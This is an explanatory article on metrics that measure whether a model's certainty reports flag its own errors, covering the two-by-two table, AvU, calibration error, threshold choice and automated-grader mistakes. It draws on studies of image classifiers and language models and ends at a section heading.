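# Joint accuracy-and-certainty metrics: measuring whether a model's uncertainty flags its own errors

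## The four possible outcomes of an answer and a certainty report

Joint accuracy-and-certainty metrics are scores that measure how well a machine-learning model's reports of doubt identify its wrong answers. They combine whether each answer is correct with whether the model reported being certain of it. Image-recognition researchers named the scores between 2018 and 2020, and others now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

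A person who gets many answers from a model and cannot verify all of them wants to know which ones to check. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Among those who used such systems, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% checked selectively and 11% did not check at all. The true rate of checking is probably lower, since some respondents who claimed to verify everything also admitted to relying uncritically on the chatbot's summaries. Some selective checkers relied on their impression of the answer. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This approach misses every error that looks right. Several respondents asked for a confidence score beside the answer.

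In *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They proposed sending images on which a network is uncertain to a medical expert for a second opinion. This only helps if the network tends to get those images wrong.

An answer here is any output that someone can mark right or wrong, such as a reply to a factual question, a diagnosis from a scan, or the label a network gives to part of a photograph, and its correctness is that mark. A confidence score is a number attached to the answer, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher number should mean that the answer is more likely to be right. A certainty report is coarser, with only two values, certain and uncertain, and a report of uncertainty is called a flag. Sometimes the model gives the report itself. Park,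 Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put each question to a language model in two separate contexts, once to get the answer and once to ask whether the model knew it, yes or no. In other work, the evaluator picks a threshold and treats every answer whose confidence falls below it as uncertain.

### The two-by-two table

Two yes-or-no facts give four combinations. Take an imaginary model that has answered 1,000 questions, with these results:

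| | Certain | Uncertain (flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 720 (n_ac) | 80 (n_au) | 800 |
| Inaccurate | 60 (n_ic) | 140 (n_iu) | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The symbols stand for the numbers of accurate-certain, accurate-uncertain, inaccurate-certain and inaccurate-uncertain answers. Suppose a user checks all 220 flagged answers and accepts the other 780. The user finds 140 errors and misses 60. Because one answer in five is wrong, finding 140 errors by checking answers at random would take about 700 checks, so the flags save this user about 480 checks.

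The 720 accurate-certain answers are right, and nobody spends time checking them. The 140 inaccurate-uncertain answers are failures of the model's knowledge, but the model marked them as uncertain, so evaluators count them in its favour when they judge its uncertainty.

Accurate-uncertain answers are false alarms. The user either checks a correct answer or discards it. Asgharnezhad and colleagues call this "a fortunate outcome" because the answer was right. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026), an evaluation of a network that reconstructs three-dimensional points from images, argues that such cases should not count against a model. Both positions draw on a starting assumption of Mukhoti and Gal's *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), that a confident prediction should be accurate, whereas an unconfident one may or may not be. A network may have seen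 few examples of an object class in training, have good reason for doubt, and still label the object correctly. It is reasonable not to penalize such doubt, but doing so ignores the user's time. In the example, 80 of the 220 checks, more than a third, find no error, and a model that flagged all of its answers would give the user no guidance.

The remaining 60 answers, wrong and unflagged, are usually the worst case because a user who relies on the flags never checks them. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) likewise considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence because it "gives a false sense of security".

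Experiments on people suggest that the harm can go beyond a missed check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying that they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without the advice, got fewer right, and were more confident. Some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Rewarding accuracy weakened the effect but did not remove it. Because the advice was mostly wrong, the effect would probably differ in size for a model that is right four times in five, but there is little reason to expect it to reverse on the questions that model gets wrong.

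The four outcomes can be very uneven in practice. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* tested a brain-tumour classifier on 450 MRI cases. With a confidence threshold of 0.9 for certainty, the published figures give 420 accurate-certain cases, 11 accurate-uncertain, 15 inaccurate-certain and 4 inaccurate-uncertain. A doctor who reviewed only the 15 cases flagged as uncertain would catch 4 of the 19 errors. The study points out that this is partly because 435 of the 450 predictions had a confidence above 0.9, so most of the errors were bound to be among them.

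However, the seriousness of an unflagged error depends on what the answer is for. One respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues trusted the chatbot completely "if it's ok to be wrong" and only to 70 or 80% otherwise. For a list of ideas, 60 hidden errors may well be less of a problem than 220 checks.

We also can't assume that people check what a model flags. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people making decisions with a language model's help, found that their behaviour depended on where in the response the uncertainty appeared. Uncertainty shown on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) made users agree with the model more. Uncertainty shown at the level of relations within the response led them to search the internet less and check fewer of the links provided. The four counts record only whether flags fall on right or wrong answers, and a flag on a wrong answer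 can still fail if its design makes people agree with the answer more or check it less.

### Accuracy and calibration error

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. In the example it is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, and it would stay at 80% if the flags all moved to different answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows why this matters with results from SimpleQA, a test of questions with a single right answer. The model o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and declined to answer only 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and declined 52%. OpenAI considers errors worse than abstentions, which favors gpt-5-thinking-mini, but a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first.

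Expected calibration error, or ECE, works on confidence scores. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its record, so that about 70% of the answers given with a confidence near 0.7 turn out to be right. To compute ECE, the evaluator sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by their confidence. In each bin the evaluator takes the average confidence and the accuracy, and notes the gap between the two, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

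ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b their accuracy and conf_b their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Suppose the imaginary model gave each of its 780 certain answers a confidence of 0.95, and each of its 220 flagged answers 0.40. The certain answers were right 92.3% of the time, a gap of 0.027 between confidence and accuracy. The flagged answers were right 36.4% of the time, a gap of 0.036. ECE is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.78 × 0.027 + 0.22 × 0.036, or about 0.029. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, so the model is slightly overconfident. ECE would be the same if the model were underconfident by the same amounts.

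The evaluator chooses the number of bins. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested language models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, used ten bins of equal width and noted that the results are sensitive to this choice. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so nobody can tell from a single answer whether its confidence of 0.7 was justified. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a model reports low confidence when it is wrong. The brain-tumour classifier had an ECE of 0.0165, even though 15 of its 19 errors had a confidence above 0.9.

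### Missing knowledge and noisy input

A model can have two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data reduces it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It classifies cats poorly and with low confidence, and more pictures of cats would improve both its accuracy and its confidence. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same quality does not remove it. For example, if someone measures a table many times with the same ruler, each reading will still be slightly off. Disagreement among the people who label the data is also aleatoric, and it can be large. Asgharnezhad and colleagues cite findings that radiologists disagree with their colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the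 time.

Mukhoti and Gal showed the difference in photographs of city streets. They used networks that label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They ran each network repeatedly on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and estimated uncertainty from the spread of the results. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty was high inside objects that confused the network, such as the bonnet of the car carrying the camera. A measure that combined both kinds of uncertainty was also high along the outlines of cars and pedestrians, where noise in the data is likely.

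In a language model, a birthday that never appeared in the training text would be an epistemic gap, and a question with two readings is closer to the aleatoric case. A user cannot tell from a plain report of "uncertain" which kind it is, though the remedies differ. For example, the remedy is another scan if the first was blurred, but a specialist if the disease is unfamiliar.

Some errors occur when neither kind of uncertainty is high. *SECURE-AI* (2026) examined the mistakes of a system that detects coughs in sound recordings. When the system missed a cough because of background noise, muffling or low volume, its aleatoric uncertainty was moderate to high and its confidence was lower, so a threshold could flag the error. The system also mistook people counting aloud, isolated letters and even silence for coughs, and both uncertainty estimates were low in these cases. Signals based on the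 system's probabilities did not flag these errors, which the paper describes as the more consequential omission in a clinic. A measure of how far a recording lies from familiar ones in the network's internal representation did flag them. A model's uncertainty estimate can be wrong, just as its answer can, and a wrong answer is classed as inaccurate-certain when the estimate is too low.

### Two naming schemes, and the ordinary confusion matrix

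The table resembles the more familiar confusion matrix, which crosses each item's true class with the class the model predicted. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example in which a model classifies 600 test images by whether they show a truck. The model recognised 13 trucks (true positives), missed 137 (false negatives), mistook 5 other things for trucks (false positives) and correctly passed over 445 (true negatives). These figures do not include the model's certainty. The joint table includes certainty but drops the classes, so it counts both missed trucks and things mistaken for trucks as inaccurate, and distinguishes wrong answers only by whether the model flagged them.

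The terminology does little to keep the two tables apart. Mukhoti and Gal, who introduced the four counts for patches of an image, call their table a confusion matrix, and Asgharnezhad and colleagues call theirs an "uncertainty confusion matrix". They also name the cells differently:

| Count in the example | Accurate/inaccurate scheme (2018) | True/false scheme (2020) | Counterpart in an ordinary confusion matrix |
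|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | accurate-certain | true certainty | true negative |
| 80 | accurate-uncertain | false uncertainty | false positive |
| 60 | inaccurate-certain | false certainty | false negative |
| 140 | inaccurate-uncertain | true uncertainty | true positive |

*An Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Defect Detection in Casting Products* (2021) adopted the true/false names, and *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) uses the accurate/inaccurate ones. In the true/false scheme, "true" and "false" directly describe only the certainty report, so a "true uncertainty" is a wrong answer correctly flagged as uncertain. The last column treats the flag as a test for errors, in which a positive result means the answer may be wrong.

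Diagnostic labels and uncertainty labels are easy to confuse. In the COVID-19 study, the network classified one healthy patient's X-ray as COVID-19 with an uncertainty of 0.45, above the threshold of 0.3 that Asgharnezhad and colleagues chose for their main comparison. The result is a false positive as a diagnosis, but the uncertainty confusion matrix counts it as a true uncertainty, the counterpart of a true positive.

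## How each answer is judged correct or wrong, and certain or uncertain

Most models produce an uncertainty score rather than a flag, so an evaluator filling in the two-by-two table must choose which score to use and a cut-off between certain and uncertain. For free-text answers, a person or a program must also decide which ones are right. Different choices can produce very different counts from the same answers.

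### Uncertainty from a classifier's probabilities

An image classifier gives each class a probability, and the simplest confidence score is the highest of them. Predictive entropy uses all of the probabilities:

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c. If a network choosing between cat, dog and fox gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. The maximum grows with the number of classes and reaches 6.91 for a thousand. An entropy of 1 therefore means serious doubt among three classes but much less among a thousand, so a threshold chosen for one task may make no sense for another.

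Entropy cannot distinguish a network that always splits its probability between two classes from a network whose output is unstable. Mukhoti and Gal therefore also used mutual information, which compares the results of their repeated passes over the same image:

I = H(average of the passes) − average of H(each pass)

If two passes both give cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the passes are both 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If one pass gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, the average prediction is still 0.5 each, with an entropy of 0.69. But each pass has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. The first pattern suggests aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic. A network with no random parts gives the same output on every pass, so its mutual information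 is always zero.

The choice of uncertainty measure affects which answers count as uncertain. In Mukhoti and Gal's tests on street photographs, their best network flagged 91% of its errors when they used entropy and 71% when they used mutual information. Entropy also produced more false alarms.

### Uncertainty from a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time and gives each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, and evaluators usually take its logarithm. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −1.02. Longer answers tend to score lower because they contain more tokens, so some evaluators divide by the number of tokens, which gives −0.34 here. Even then, probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Chicago" and "He comes from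 Chicago".

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and applies the entropy formula to the groups. If seven answers out of ten name Chicago and three name Boston, the entropy is 0.61. This method needs only the text of the answers, whereas log-probability needs access to the model's internal probabilities.

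The evaluator can also ask the model about its own answer. The model may state a percentage, or reply yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. A yes-or-no reply needs no threshold to serve as a flag, but the evaluator cannot adjust it if the model nearly always says yes. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, Park and colleagues found that GPT 5.2 said yes to 93% of the questions, Gemini 3 Flash to 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82%. The few noes were not very informative either. When GPT 5.2 said it did not know, its answers were still correct 54% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were correct 82% of the time.

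### Errors that a model repeats

Signals from a single model can miss an error the model makes every time. If ten samples all name the same wrong city, their agreement is perfect and the semantic entropy is zero. The log-probability is probably high too, since a model rarely repeats an answer ten times unless it assigns that answer a high probability.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for such errors by comparing models. They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included factual questions, translation, summaries and mathematics. For each prompt, they measured how much a model's responses differed in meaning from one another and from the other models' responses. They subtracted the first difference from the second and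 used the result as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

They then looked at only the 5% of responses where the model varied least. Even there, wrong responses showed significantly more disagreement with other models than correct ones did. Disagreement separated right from wrong best when the model's own answers hardly varied, and less well as they varied more. Earlier methods that consulted a second model only when the first one's answers varied to some extent therefore skipped the cases where a second model helps most.

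Adding disagreement between models to the variation in one model's own answers improved the ranking of answers on all ten tasks on average. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Both methods used ten samples, either all from one model or two from each of five. The largest gain was 0.15, on questions that require facts from several documents. On SimpleQA, the probability rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not far above chance.

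Models with similar training data may share an error, and comparing their answers then won't reveal it. Disagreement is also a poor signal when many different answers are right, which is why it worked badly for summaries. Hamidieh and colleagues call the variation within one model aleatoric, but it can also be epistemic, since a model may vary its guesses because it never learned the answer.

### Stated percentages and round numbers

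Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 leave most of the scale unused. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for their confidence on general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

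This clustering limits what a threshold can do. LLaMA-4-Maverick reported exactly 90 on 35.6% of the questions, so an evaluator who counts 90 as certain and another who requires more than 90 will classify more than a third of its answers differently. About a fifth of the answers to which Gemini gave 100 were wrong, and no threshold can separate them from the correct answers that also got 100.

When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20, every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than on a scale from 0 to 100. Their efficiency score for this separation rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 did worst. However, the efficiency score requires a cut-off, which Dai and Wang set at 90% and 95% of the scale. Both 19 and 20 exceed 90% on the scale from 0 to 20, but only 5 does on the scale from 0 to 5. Part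 of the difference between scales may therefore come from where the numbers the models give most often fall relative to the cut-off.

Changing the ends of the scale mostly made results worse. With a range from 60 to 100, the models' reports crowded near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. With a range from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the range, and most reports were still multiples of five. Dai and Wang suspect that models report round numbers partly because these are common in their training text. If so, a stated 95 reflects both the model's estimate that it is right and a habit learned from that text.

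### Where to put the threshold

Most evaluators set the threshold from a validation set, a collection of examples held back from training. Mukhoti and Gal used the mean uncertainty on this set. They also suggested a point between the lowest and highest values:

u_th = u_min + t (u_max − u_min)

The evaluator chooses t between 0 and 1. At t = 1 nothing is uncertain, and as t approaches 0 nearly everything is. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* used the median instead. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, took the midpoint between the mean uncertainty of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones:

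u_th = (ū_correct + ū_wrong) / 2

Ten invented answers show how these rules differ. For simplicity, the same ten answers serve to set the threshold and to fill the table.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

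| Rule | Threshold | n_ac | n_au | n_ic | n_iu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Midpoint between correct and wrong means | 0.40 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Halfway between minimum and maximum | 0.52 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Changing the threshold moves answers between the columns of the two-by-two table but never between its rows, so seven answers are correct under every rule. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40 removes the flags from F and G, which are both correct. Raising it to 0.52 also removes the flag from H, which is wrong. None of the rules flags D, a wrong answer with an uncertainty of only 0.14. A threshold of 0.12 would catch it, but would flag seven answers in all, four of them correct. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work an unnecessary check takes.

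Extreme values affect some rules more than others. If J had an uncertainty of 2.00, the threshold halfway between minimum and maximum would rise to 1.02, and only J would be flagged. The mean would rise to 0.45, so G would no longer be flagged. The median would not change. But the median flags about half of the answers however many are wrong, which limits the score a very accurate model can reach. The midpoint rule is the only one of the four that depends on which answers are wrong, so it needs graded answers, and any grading mistakes will shift the threshold.

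A threshold may also stop working when the data change. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), a paper on networks that outline objects in images, reports that on some unfamiliar kinds of images the network's uncertainty may rise across most pixels, so that most count as uncertain even when the predictions are accurate. Ranking the pixels by uncertainty was still informative. Even on image collections where the joint score was low, a randomly chosen wrong pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correct one more than 70% of the time. A new threshold might have recovered some of this information, but people using a network often have to set the threshold before they see the new images. The paper describes the extra caution as desirable where safety is at stake. That is reasonable if the alternative is to trust a network on images it was not trained for, but it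 leaves a human checker with many pixels to review.

### Image patches and continuous outputs

A network that labels every pixel of an image produces millions of answers, which the evaluator has to group. Mukhoti and Gal moved a 4×4-pixel window across each image. They counted each patch it covered as accurate if the network labelled more than half of the 16 pixels correctly, and as uncertain if the patch's average uncertainty exceeded the threshold. They chose patches because uncertainty tends to cover regions of neighbouring pixels, and because a single verdict on the whole image would not be very useful.

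Scoring by patch can hide errors that the network did flag. For example, a patch on a pedestrian's outline might have ten correct pixels and six wrong ones. If the network is very uncertain about those six, they may raise the patch's average uncertainty above the threshold. The patch then counts as accurate-uncertain, a false alarm, even though the network was uncertain about the pixels it got wrong.

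Some outputs are measurements, such as distances or positions, and are almost never exactly right. For these, the evaluator needs a second threshold, for the size of the error. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* counted a reconstructed point as accurate if it lay less than 1 millimetre from the true surface.

*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* studied a network for self-driving cars that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects. Nine numbers describe each box: three for position, three for size, one for the direction it faces and two for velocity. The study judged boxes in two ways. In the first, a box counted as wrong if its ℓ2 error, a distance between the predicted and true numbers, was above the mean error on the validation set. In the second, a box counted as wrong if its intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes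 share divided by the total volume they cover, was below 0.4. In both cases, a box counted as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the mean.

The study's own method, MC-GLM, makes ten small random changes to the network's weights and measures how much each box shifts. The study compared it with GLM, a slower method that calculates the effect of such changes directly, and with MCI, which switches off random parts of the network:

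| Method | Inaccurate boxes flagged (IoU / ℓ2) | Certain boxes that were accurate (IoU / ℓ2) | Boxes either accurate-certain or inaccurate-uncertain (IoU / ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-GLM | 40% / 40% | 92% / 95% | 62% / 62% |
| GLM | 14% / 10% | 92% / 93% | 64% / 66% |
| MCI | 9% / 10% | 92% / 95% | 87% / 90% |

MC-GLM flagged far more of the errors but has the lowest figures in the last column, because it also flagged many accurate boxes. The study argues that an uncertainty method cannot control how many accurate boxes it flags, so a low figure here is not necessarily a fault. That argument is only partly right, since the number of flags also depends on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. Still, the last column is a poor guide on its own. With larger changes to the weights, MC-GLM's figure rose to between 92% and 94%, but it flagged only 1% of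 the inaccurate boxes.

When the threshold is the detector's mean error, a box counts as inaccurate if its error is above that mean. Even an excellent detector therefore has inaccurate boxes, and a better detector faces a stricter standard. This matters little when every method uses the same detector, but it would make comparisons between detectors hard to interpret. A fixed limit, such as 1 millimetre, avoids the problem if the limit suits the purpose.

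### Mistakes by automated graders

Grading is easy when the answer is a letter or a class label. With free text, a program that requires an exact match will reject "Chicago, Illinois" if the reference answer is "Chicago". Other programs count shared words or compare meanings, and many evaluators now use a second language model to grade. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 91% used automated grading, and only 23% of those that did checked the grader against human judgments.

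A grading mistake puts an answer in the wrong row of the table, and which row depends on whether the model flagged the answer as uncertain. A correct answer that the grader rejects is wrongly counted as a hidden error if unflagged and as a success if flagged. A wrong answer that the grader accepts is wrongly counted as justified certainty if unflagged and as a false alarm if flagged.

The imaginary model from the first section gave 800 correct and 200 wrong answers and flagged 140 of the wrong ones. If a strict grader rejects one in ten of the correct answers, flagged or not, 72 answers move from accurate-certain to inaccurate-certain, and 8 from accurate-uncertain to inaccurate-uncertain. The model now appears to have made 280 errors and flagged 148 of them. The share of errors flagged drops from 70% to 53%, although neither the answers nor the flags have changed. If a lenient grader instead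 accepts one in ten of the wrong answers, flagged or not, the model appears to have made 180 errors and flagged 126, so the share stays at 70%. An accurate model also gives many more correct answers that a strict grader could reject than wrong answers that a lenient grader could accept.

This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the model's confidence, which is often untrue. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work showing that answer length affects both graders and uncertainty measures. For example, a long answer tends to have a low log-probability, and too small a share of its words may match a short reference answer. If the grader rejects the answer for this reason, log-probability looks better at finding errors than it is.

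To measure the effect of grading errors, Ilia and Aziz had people grade the answers four small language models gave to 300 factual questions, 100 of them ambiguous. Where two people graded the same answers, they mostly agreed. The researchers then ranked seven uncertainty measures by how well they separated correct from wrong answers, first using the human grades and then using those of various automated graders. They sorted the automated graders into good, medium and bad by F1 score, which measures agreement with the human grades on a scale from 0 to 1.

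The uncertainty measures that scored best under human grading often lost the most under other graders. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had the highest score under human grading, 0.92, but lost an average of 0.11 under good graders and 0.22 under medium ones. For Qwen 7B on the same questions, predictive entropy ranked last of the seven measures under human grading, but its average rank under bad graders was 1.3, while the best measure under human grading averaged 6.3. In a few cases, the best measure kept its score or gained.

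Even among graders that agreed well with humans, with F1 scores of about 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of uncertainty measures much better than others. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking a grader on the same models and uncertainty measures that it will help to evaluate. They found that 100 human-graded answers for each combination of model and question set were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. Their questions all had short answers, and longer answers are probably at least as hard to grade. Hamidieh and colleagues used a language model to grade the long answers in their comparison of models, so their figures also depend on how well that grader worked.

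## The scores computed from the four counts

Once an evaluator has filled in the two-by-two table, each score is a fraction made from its counts. The imaginary model from the first section, with 720 accurate-certain, 80 accurate-uncertain, 60 inaccurate-certain and 140 inaccurate-uncertain answers, gives these results:

| Score | Question it answers | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when certain | How often is an unflagged answer right? | n_ac / (n_ac + n_ic) | 720/780 = 0.923 |
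| Uncertainty sensitivity | What share of its errors did the model flag? | n_iu / (n_iu + n_ic) | 140/200 = 0.70 |
| Uncertainty specificity | What share of its correct answers did the model leave unflagged? | n_ac / (n_ac + n_au) | 720/800 = 0.90 |
| Uncertainty precision | How often is a flagged answer wrong? | n_iu / (n_iu + n_au) | 140/220 = 0.636 |
| Accuracy-versus-uncertainty score (AvU) | How often does the certainty report match the answer's correctness? | (n_ac + n_iu) / (n_ac + n_au + n_ic + n_iu) | 860/1,000 = 0.86 |

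If a user accepts every unflagged answer from this model, about one in 13 will be wrong, based on the model's accuracy when certain.

Mukhoti and Gal proposed accuracy when certain, uncertainty sensitivity and PAvPU ("Patch Accuracy vs Patch Uncertainty"), a version of AvU for patches of street photographs. Krishnan and Tickoo applied the PAvPU formula to single predictions and shortened the name to AvU. Asgharnezhad and colleagues added specificity and precision, and renamed AvU "uncertainty accuracy". Park and colleagues call AvU "raw alignment" in their work on language models, and also report two failure ratios. Their "yes failure ratio" is the share of wrong answers among those the model claimed to know, or 1 minus accuracy when certain. Their "no failure ratio" is 1 minus precision, so Gemini 3 Flash's ratio of 77% on TriviaQA means a precision of 23%.

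PAvPU and the other patch scores depend on whether the evaluator pools the patches of all images or computes a score for each image and averages the results. Suppose one photograph has a single inaccurate patch, which the network flagged, and another has 99, of which it flagged 33. The two sensitivities are 1 and 0.33, and their average is 0.67. Pooling the patches gives 34 flagged out of 100 inaccurate ones, a sensitivity of 0.34.

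### Rows, columns and the total

Sensitivity and specificity each use one row of the table. Sensitivity divides by the number of wrong answers and specificity by the number of right ones. The other two conditional scores use the columns: accuracy when certain divides by the number of unflagged answers, and precision by the number of flagged ones. Only AvU uses all four counts, and it is an average of the two row scores, weighted by how many answers are right and wrong:

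AvU = accuracy × specificity + (1 − accuracy) × sensitivity

In the example this is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.86.

Because AvU adds two counts, models that behave very differently can have the same score. Another model might also get 800 of 1,000 answers right, never flag a correct answer, and flag only 60 of its 200 errors. Its AvU would also be 0.86, but its sensitivity would be 0.30. A third model with the same accuracy might flag all 200 errors along with 140 correct answers, for an AvU of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 1.

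Publishing AvU alone therefore leaves out what a user most needs to know, which is whether the model flags its errors. *An Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Defect Detection in Casting Products* reports an AvU of between 97% and 99% for four systems that inspect photographs of pump parts, without the counts or the other scores. The test set was a quarter of 1,300 images, so the best system's 99% leaves about three images in the two unfavourable cells. Those three could be false alarms, which would have taken an engineer a few minutes to check, or unflagged errors, which may have been most of the errors the system made.

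The counts also ignore how far an uncertainty value lies from the threshold. A wrong answer with uncertainty just above the threshold counts the same as one with the highest possible uncertainty. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly points out that a model can achieve a high AvU even when the sizes of its uncertainty values are poor.

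### Flagging everything or nothing

The next table shows what the example model would score if it gave the same 1,000 answers but flagged all of them, none of them, or 220 at random. The figures for random flagging are averages. Some scores are undefined when the model flags all or none of its answers, because their denominator is zero.

| Score | All flagged | None flagged | 220 flagged at random |
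|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when certain | undefined | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uncertainty sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Uncertainty specificity | 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Uncertainty precision | 0.20 | undefined | 0.20 |
| AvU | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A model can get perfect sensitivity by flagging everything and perfect specificity by flagging nothing, so neither means much without the other. The column scores are better judged against the random column, where flags carry no information. There, precision equals the error rate, here 0.20, and accuracy when certain equals plain accuracy. The example model's precision of 0.636 is about three times the random value.

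Mukhoti and Gal ran into the undefined case when they plotted their scores against the threshold. Their networks were uncertain about every patch at a threshold of zero, so Mukhoti and Gal began the curve for accuracy when certain at 10% of the range. They also noticed that the PAvPU values at the two ends of the range add up to 1. This must happen because PAvPU equals the fraction of inaccurate patches when every patch is uncertain, and the fraction of accurate patches when every patch is certain.

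Sensitivity is undefined when a model makes no errors, and specificity is undefined when it gets nothing right. A score based on only a few answers is defined but unstable. For example, if a strict threshold leaves only three certain answers, accuracy when certain can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Software that fills in 0 or 1 for an undefined score will distort any average over images or sets of questions.

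### Two probabilities that are easy to swap

Specificity is p(certain | accurate), the probability that an answer is unflagged given that it is right. Accuracy when certain is p(accurate | certain), the probability that an answer is right given that it is unflagged. Both have the 720 accurate-certain answers as their numerator, and in the example they are 0.90 and 0.923, close enough that a mix-up would be hard to spot. They are equal whenever a model has as many false alarms as unflagged errors, but they can also differ widely. If the model reported certainty on only ten answers and all ten were right, its accuracy when certain would be 1 and its specificity 10/800, or about 0.01.

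Furlong, Alsafadi and colleagues (2024) swap the two in the text of *Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift*. In pressurized water reactors, corrosion products and boron can build up on the fuel rods and shift where in the core the power is produced. They trained a network on data from the Catawba Nuclear Station to predict which fuel assemblies this would affect. They ran the network 50 times on each input with random parts switched off, and counted a prediction as certain if the favoured outcome's probability exceeded the other's by more than 0.4 on average.

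The study divides the number of correct, certain predictions by the number of all certain predictions and gets 0.947, so by this formula 94.7% of the certain predictions were correct. But its conclusions state that "94.7% of correct predictions were found to be certain", which is a different claim. The study also reports an AvU of 0.873 and a sensitivity of 0.635. If all three figures describe the same predictions, about 90.6% of the correct predictions were certain, so the network flagged roughly 9% of its correct predictions as uncertain, not the 5% that the conclusions imply.

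Alternatively, the sentence may be right and the formula wrong. If so, the other figures imply that only 76% of the predictions were correct, whereas the printed formula implies 88%. Furlong and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 92.3% for the network, so the printed formula is more likely to be right.

The difference matters most for the remaining 5.3%. The study's table labels these predictions correct but uncertain, which suggests harmless caution. Under the formula, 5.3% is the share of certain predictions that were wrong, and an engineer who relied on the flags would not have checked those errors.

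### The chest X-ray study

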